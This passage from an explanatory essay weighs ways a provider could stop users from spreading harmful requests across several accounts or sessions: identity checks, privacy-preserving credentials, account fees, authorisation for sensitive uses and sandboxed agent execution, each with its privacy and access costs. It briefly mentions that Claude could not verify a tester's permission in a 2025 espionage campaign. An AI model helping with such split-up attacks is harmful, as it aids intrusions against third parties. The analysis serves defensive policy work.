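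Reliable identity checks would let the shop connect the copycat's three accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest studying links that are harder to spread across accounts, such as payment details and device information. But the shop would then have a named record of who has a fish allergy, coeliac disease or high blood pressure. A chatbot provider's records could be much more sensitive. Identity checks also exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

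Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which can let someone prove they have passed a check without revealing their name. These could reduce the loss of privacy if they limit how many accounts one person can hold. But the provider can't tell from an account limit alone which requests belong together, and a credential that allows more linking offers less privacy.

Charging for new accounts or limiting how many requests they can make would make every retry harder. Suppose the shop charged £5 to open an account. A competitor who wanted the recipe would pay £15 for three accounts, while a parent checking for allergens might go elsewhere. A fee should deter casual misuse better than it deters a well-funded group, and it will be hardest on people with the least money.

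Requiring authorisation only for sensitive uses would protect ordinary users' privacy better than checking everyone's identity. The shop could give full nutritional details to registered dietitians and be more cautious with everyone else. In cybersecurity, a provider could ask for proof that a tester has permission to examine a particular system. Claude had no way to check for such permission in the 2025 espionage campaign. Requiring authorisation would still make access harder for students and independent researchers, and an authorised person could misuse what they receive.

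A provider may also be able to control how people use the answers. It could run an agent's code in a sandbox and allow it to act only on approved systems, which would make it hard for a user to combine pieces from different sessions elsewhere. That may suit companies that already run agents on a provider's servers, but it restricts developers who need to run their code elsewhere. It does little for factual questions, because the provider can't control what people do with information once they have read it.
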